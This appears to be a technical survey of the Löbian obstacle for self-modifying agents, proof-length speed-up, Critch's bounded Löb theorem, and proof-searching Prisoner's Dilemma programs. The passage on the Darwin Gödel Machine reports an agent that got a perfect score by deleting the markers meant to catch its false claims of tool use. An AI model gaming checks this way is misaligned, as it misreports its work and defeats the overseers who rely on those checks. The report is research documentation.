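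The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ + Con(T₀), let T₂ be T₁ + Con(T₁), and so on. Suppose the goal is that some event never happens, and that a finite calculation would reveal any violation. If the sentence stating that the event never happens were false, T₀ would prove its negation by carrying out the calculation. So if T₀ proves the sentence and is consistent, the sentence is true. An agent using T₁ can make this argument, so it can trust a successor using T₀. Similarly, an agent that starts with T₁₀ can approve a successor with T₉, which can approve one with T₈, and so on until the agent is using PA after ten replacements.

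Each replacement loses theorems, such as Con(T₉) in the step from T₁₀ to T₉. Because T₉ does not prove Con(T₉), Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem implies that some sentences provable in both systems also have much longer proofs in T₉. For any computable function f, there is such a sentence whose shortest proof in T₉ is longer than f(n), where n is the length of its shortest proof in T₁₀. The successor may therefore be unable to use a theorem in practice even though its system still proves it. The sentences G_N are examples if the agent uses PA + Con(PA) and its successor uses PA.

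The agent could give its successor the results it has already proved for sentences like G_N, which a finite check would settle. That doesn't help with questions the agent never considered, and an agent builds a successor partly to answer those.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give technical ways around the obstacle but consider the underlying puzzle only partly solved. They leave open how to extend the approach to agents that reason with probabilities or have limited resources. In the online discussion of the draft, a critic objected that there are so many possible AI designs that work on any single one is unlikely to matter. According to the announcement, the model is far from a realistic AI, but the work is like describing perfect chess play with unlimited computing power, which does not produce a practical chess program but does show that one understands the problem. The comparison is weaker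 for proof length, because longer proofs would not hinder an agent with unlimited resources.

### Checking a stronger system up to a fixed length

An agent might prefer to move up the chain to T + α and check the new system only for proofs short enough for it to use. Ideally, T would prove that these short proofs have true conclusions. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem implies that the length of the proofs T needs for this has no computable bound when T does not prove α.

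Let φ be a theorem of T with an m-symbol proof in T + α. Suppose there were a computable function g such that T could always prove "if φ has a proof of at most m symbols in T + α, then φ" in at most g(m) symbols. T can also prove that the m-symbol proof is valid, using a number of symbols polynomial in m. Combining these gives a proof of φ in T, so g(m) plus a polynomial in m would bound the speed-up. The speed-up has no computable bound, so no such g exists.

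A less demanding check is bounded consistency, which means that a theory has no proof of a contradiction up to a given length. T has polynomial-length proofs of its own bounded consistency, but Pudlák conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of T + Con(T). If so, an agent using T could not check this natural upgrade with short proofs, even up to a fixed length.

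Proving the conjecture would show that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a certificate that is easy to check, and coNP is the class where every "no" answer has one. The claim that a system has no proof of a contradiction within n symbols is of the coNP kind, because such a proof would refute it and be easy to check. If NP were equal to coNP, every true claim of this kind would also have a short certificate. We could then take a system T with an axiom saying that these certificates are reliable. T would have short proofs of bounded consistency for every consistent system, including T + Con(T), contrary to the conjecture. The implication goes only one way, so a proof of P ≠ NP alone would not settle the conjecture, which Freund and Pakhomov described as open in December 2017.

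A more general version is that for every system S there is some T whose bounded consistency has no polynomial-length proofs in S. *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* (2023) relates this to whether there is an *optimal* proof system for propositional logic, one whose proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other. If there is none, then for every S there is also a T such that, for any sentence φ that T doesn't prove, S has no short proofs that T lacks short proofs of φ. An agent using S might want to know that a successor using T will not soon prove "it is safe to switch off the cooling". If there is no optimal proof system, then for some successors the agent has no short proof of this.

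T can have polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of a stronger system. Pavel Hrubeš showed this by adding to T true sentences that T does not prove. His sentences are self-referential, and Freund and Pakhomov give a more natural example for PA.

PA is the union of a sequence of fragments, where the xth fragment allows induction only for formulas up to complexity x. Con(PA) amounts to the claim that every fragment is consistent. Let F be a certain computable function whose computation always finishes, but which grows so fast that PA can't prove this. *Slow consistency*, written Con*(PA), is the statement that for every x, if the computation of F(x) finishes, then the xth fragment is consistent. Con*(PA) is true if PA is consistent, but PA can't prove it, and PA + Con*(PA) still can't prove Con(PA).

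Freund and Pakhomov show that PA has polynomial-length proofs that PA + Con*(PA) has no contradiction of at most n symbols. A single PA proof shows that, for every n, there is no such contradiction if F(n) finishes. For each n, PA also has a polynomial-length proof that F(n) finishes. The first step fails if Con(PA) replaces Con*(PA), so this method cannot refute Pudlák's conjecture.

An agent using PA could therefore adopt slow consistency after a feasible check. Since PA does not prove Con*(PA), the new axiom shortens some proofs beyond any computable bound. But the check rules out only short contradictions, and a false sentence can have a short proof in a system whose shortest contradiction is enormous. The agent can rely on a conclusion only if its falsity would lead to a contradiction within n symbols. The agent could settle many such claims directly in PA with similar effort, so the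 main benefit is that one check covers all of them.

### Changing the logic or giving up proof

Some responses to the Löbian obstacle change the rules for belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) starts from the standard logics of knowledge and belief, in which □φ means that an agent knows or believes φ. Löb's theorem holds in any such logic if the agent can consider self-referential sentences, believes whatever the logic proves, believes the consequences of its beliefs, and believes that it has the beliefs it has.

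The usual logic of belief has the last three features and adds an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. This combination becomes inconsistent once self-reference is available. The axiom implies "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true", since the "if" part is always false. The agent believes this implication because the logic proves it, and by Löb's theorem it then believes the contradiction. The standard logics of knowledge fail in a similar way, because they assume that whatever is known is true.

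Ahrenbach proposes two logics with relaxed axioms that avoid this result but keep the principle that knowledge implies truth. They may suit an agent whose beliefs are not simply the theorems of one formal system. For an agent that believes exactly what PA proves, the conditions behind Löb's theorem are facts about provability in PA, so they still hold if the agent is described in a different logic.

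The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces proof with testing. It keeps an archive of coding agents, lets selected agents modify their own code, and tests the modified agents on programming tasks. The underlying language model does not change. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which uses real software issues, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

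No step in this process requires an agent to trust its successor's proofs, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise, and a useful change can go ahead even if its shortest proof is astronomically long. But the risk that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to avoid returns, because an agent can pass a test without doing what the test was meant to measure. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used software tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the false reports.

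## Critch's bounded Löb theorem and programs that search for proofs

By Löb's theorem, a system proves "if φ has a proof, then φ" only when it already proves φ. With a limit on proof length, the system proves "if φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then φ" for every sentence φ and every number n. Critch (2016) showed that Löb's restriction still applies when a single proof covers every n. The journal version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019).

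The theorem came out of work on programs that search for proofs about each other. In the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls that a number of people expected Löb's theorem to carry over to bounded searches. Critch had never seen a satisfactory proof and was a little suspicious of the claim.

### The theorem

Let S be a formal system such as PA, and let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, so that p(1), p(2) and so on are sentences. The theorem also uses two functions.

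The first is a proof expansion function h such that if φ has an m-symbol proof, then □_m φ has a proof of at most h(m) symbols. S must also prove this about itself, in the form □_m φ → □_h(m) □_m φ, which is called *bounded inner necessitation*.

The second is a computable function f that limits the length of proofs of p(k). For every constant c, f(k) must exceed h(c·log k) once k is large enough.

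Suppose S proves the single sentence "for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)". Then, by the theorem, there is a number k̂ such that S proves "for every k > k̂, p(k)".

The theorem needs some growth condition because p(k) contains the numeral for k, which takes about log k symbols. If f(k) were smaller than that, no proof of p(k) could fit within the limit, and S could then prove the hypothesis for any p, even "k ≠ k". When f(k) = k, every polynomial h meets the condition because any power of log k is eventually smaller than k. An exponential h does not, because 2^(c·log k) equals k^c.

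### The proof

The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem, with bounds on proof length added. It uses a computable function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that h(g(k)) stays well below f(k). If f(k) = k and h is a polynomial, g(k) = (log k)² works.

1. *A self-referential formula.* A version of Gödel's diagonal construction with a parameter gives a formula ψ(k) that means "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". S proves for all k at once that ψ(k) is equivalent to □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k).

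2. *Inserting the numeral.* The proof of that equivalence has a fixed length. Substituting the binary numeral for a particular k adds a constant multiple of log k symbols. S can prove this too, so S knows that each instance has a proof of order log k symbols.

3. *Joining proofs.* If S has proofs of A → B and of A, it can put them together and add B, so the proof of B is only slightly longer than the two combined. Suppose, inside S, that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Joining it to the proof from step 2 gives a proof of □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k), with about g(k) symbols plus a multiple of log k.

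4. *Proving that the proof exists.* On the same supposition, bounded inner necessitation gives a proof of □_g(k) ψ(k) with at most h(g(k)) symbols. Joining this to the result of step 3 gives a proof of p(k). Its length is roughly h(g(k)) + g(k) plus a multiple of log k, which is less than f(k) for large k. So S proves that □_g(k) ψ(k) implies □_f(k) p(k) for all large k.

5. *Using the hypothesis.* S also proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k). Therefore □_g(k) ψ(k) implies p(k), and this implication is equivalent to ψ(k). S has now proved ψ(k) for all large k.

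6. *Closing the loop.* Steps 1 to 5 make up one proof of fixed length. Inserting the numeral for k turns it into a proof of ψ(k) with order log k symbols, which is fewer than g(k) for large k. S can verify this, so it proves □_g(k) ψ(k). Together with ψ(k), this gives p(k).

Step 6 requires the hypothesis to have a single proof covering every k. Let p(k) be 0 = 1 for every k, so that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) is equivalent to Con_S(f(k)). S proves each of these bounded consistency statements separately, so if separate proofs were enough for the theorem, S would prove 0 = 1.

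Separate proofs for each k are not enough because they are too long. The proof of ψ(k) includes a proof of □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), and the whole proof must fit within g(k) symbols. A uniform proof gives each case in order log k symbols, whereas a proof of Con_S(f(k)) needs at least f(k)^ε. So even when S cannot prove a sentence, it can prove for each length limit that the sentence is true if it has a proof within that limit, but these proofs cannot be short for every limit.

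### Two copies of FairBot

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In *open-source game theory*, the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they choose. Earlier cooperative programs checked whether the opponent's code was identical to their own, so even a trivial difference prevented cooperation.

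Critch's *FairBot_k* instead searches for a proof in S, at most k symbols long, that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as S proves only true statements, FairBot_k never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

When FairBot_k plays against a copy of itself, each copy cooperates only after proving that the other does. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% expected the proof searches to fail and the programs to defect. They most commonly thought that a proof of cooperation would have to contain a proof about a proof about a proof, and so on without end.

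Both copies cooperate when k is large. Let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". S can prove from the program's code, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the search finds it and FairBot_k cooperates. This is the hypothesis of the theorem with f(k) = k. So S proves p(k) for every k above some k̂, and since S proves only true statements, the programs cooperate. There is no endless chain of proofs because ψ(k) refers directly to its own provability.

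The same reasoning does not prove defection. Let q(k) be "FairBot_k defects against FairBot_k". For each k, S proves □_k q(k) → q(k), as it does for any sentence in place of q(k). But FairBot_k's code gives no general reason to believe this implication, because finding a proof of q(k) would not make the program defect. For each k, the proof in S has to work through the search or use some other long argument, so the theorem does not apply.

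Critch, Dennis and Russell also consider a program that cooperates by default, unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Despite this default, two copies of it defect when k is large, because a proof of defection would be self-fulfilling in the same way.

The theorem also covers programs with different code. One example from the 2022 paper is DIMCID, which defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". According to the paper, DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) show that this is wrong in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Given a short enough proof that DIMCID defects, a few more lines prove the implication, because its "if" part is false. DIMCID would find that longer proof and defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, it therefore defects against every opponent when k is large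 enough.

### How large k has to be

The proof of cooperation is short compared with k. One general proof covers every k above k̂, and applying it to a particular k adds only on the order of log k symbols. FairBot_k could still take an enormous amount of time to find the proof if it tries strings in alphabetical order. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any search order, so a program that tried the right proof first would finish almost immediately.

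Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, worried that k̂ might not be an ordinary number. PA has *non-standard models*, which satisfy all its axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. An agent reasoning in PA can't rule out such a model. If k̂ were one of the extra numbers, Stevens argued, no real search would be long enough to find the proof.

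The claim that k̂ exists is made about S from outside S, and its meaning does not depend on a model of PA. We obtain k̂ by comparing the lengths of particular finite proofs, so it is a standard natural number, and S proves a sentence containing its numeral. FairBot_k likewise checks actual strings of at most k symbols, not elements of a model, and for every large enough standard k, one of those strings is a proof of cooperation.

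The theorem does not give a value for k̂, though, and k̂ could be too large to use even though it is an ordinary number. Levine poses the problem of finding an explicit threshold for a specific system. Solving it first requires proving inside S that f grows fast enough, because step 4 takes place inside S.

The theorem requires PA to prove the growth condition, not just for the condition to be true. For example, let f(k) be 0 if k encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1, and k otherwise. If PA is consistent, f(k) is always k, but PA cannot prove this. Let p(k) be "k does not encode a PA proof of 0 = 1". PA proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) holds for all k, because either p(k) is true, or f(k) is 0 and no proof is that short. But there is no k̂ for which PA can prove that p(k) holds for all k > k̂. If there were, PA could check the remaining numbers one by one and prove its own consistency.

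Levine proposes to establish the growth condition and then derive the threshold from a "repaired cooperation argument", which the survey mentions but does not set out. The survey also includes a more general question about Löb's theorem, which is how many symbols the shortest proof of P can need if □P → P has a proof of k symbols. Levine wants a polynomial bound with explicit constants for a standard system, and suggests starting by tabulating the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate.

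Duclaux and colleagues prove the bounded Löb theorem in Lean for a concrete system S, which is PA with two extra constants for the actions and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1. The 2022 paper assumed that h is linear, but they prove bounded inner necessitation with a polynomial h of degree 16. That proof takes up about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean. AI agents wrote most of the code, and Lean checked every theorem.

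The larger h is good enough because the proof applies it only to very short proofs. With g(k) = (log k)², h(g(k)) is about (log k)^32, which is smaller than k once k is large enough. S can prove this comparison, so the growth condition also holds inside S.

A degree of 16 is less helpful for finding a usable threshold because, ignoring constants, (log k)^32 falls below k only when k exceeds 2^256, or about 10^77. The programs may well cooperate at much smaller values of k, since 16 is only an upper bound on the degree. If h is linear, as the 2022 paper assumed, the threshold depends mainly on the constants and on the length of the fixed part of the proof.

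### When a search fails

The bounded Löb theorem applies to searches that succeed because their success would be self-fulfilling. Other outcomes depend on proving that a search fails, and that proof can take more symbols than the search allows.

Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called *AntiBot*, which searches for a proof in S, of at most k symbols, that AntiBot defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, and S would have proved something false. So if S proves only true statements, the search fails and AntiBot defects.

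The sentence "AntiBot defects against itself" is therefore true, but like G_k in the speed-up argument, its shortest proof has more than k symbols. If S could always prove in at most k symbols that a search through proofs of up to k symbols had failed, AntiBot would have found a proof of this sentence.

A symmetry argument sometimes avoids this problem. Critch, Dennis and Russell left open what happens when FairBot_k meets the program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues answer this for their S. Swapping the two actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, and also turns each of these programs into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, so for every k it defects and the other program cooperates.

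Symmetry does not settle the case of *PrudentBot*. FairBot_k cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would do better by defecting. PrudentBot_k avoids this by cooperating only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent cooperates with it, and another such proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell had asked whether a bounded PrudentBot exists, and Duclaux and colleagues construct one.

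When PrudentBot_k meets a copy of itself, it has to prove that the copy would defect against DefectBot. The copy would defect, because it would never find a proof that DefectBot cooperates, but S has to prove that this search fails. Everything follows from a contradiction, so if S had a proof of a contradiction with slightly fewer than k symbols, there would be a k-symbol proof that DefectBot cooperates. A proof that the search fails is therefore nearly a proof of Con_S(n), for some n just below k.

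If the searches succeed, both copies cooperate, and S then has a proof of Con_S(k − O(log k)) with at most k + O((log k)²) symbols. If S has no such proof, both copies defect. Duclaux and colleagues list the pair as defecting by convention but prove neither outcome. Nine of the 78 pairings among twelve other programs depend on similar questions.

The known bounds on the length of proofs of bounded consistency leave both outcomes open. The general lower bound of n^ε symbols is far too small to rule out cooperation. Pudlák's sharper bounds, a lower bound of order n/(log n)² and an upper bound of order n, are for different formalizations of logic, and the upper bound requires finitely many axioms. The system in Lean has infinitely many axioms, and the length of each proof step includes all the formulas carried along in it. Even an upper bound of order n for this system might not settle the question,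 because the proof could still take 2n symbols, which is too long for PrudentBot_k.

The original PrudentBot, which had no limit on proof length, avoided the difficulty by using PA + Con(PA) to check how its opponent treats DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues keep both searches in S, so they can only increase the limit. A bounded PrudentBot could also use S + Con(S) for the second search. In that system, there is a proof that PrudentBot_k defects against DefectBot, and its length is a constant plus a multiple of log k. Although S does not prove Con(S), it can verify for all large k at once that this short proof exists. S can then show that a k-symbol proof of mutual cooperation would make both programs cooperate. By the bounded Löb theorem, two copies of this version cooperate when k is large.
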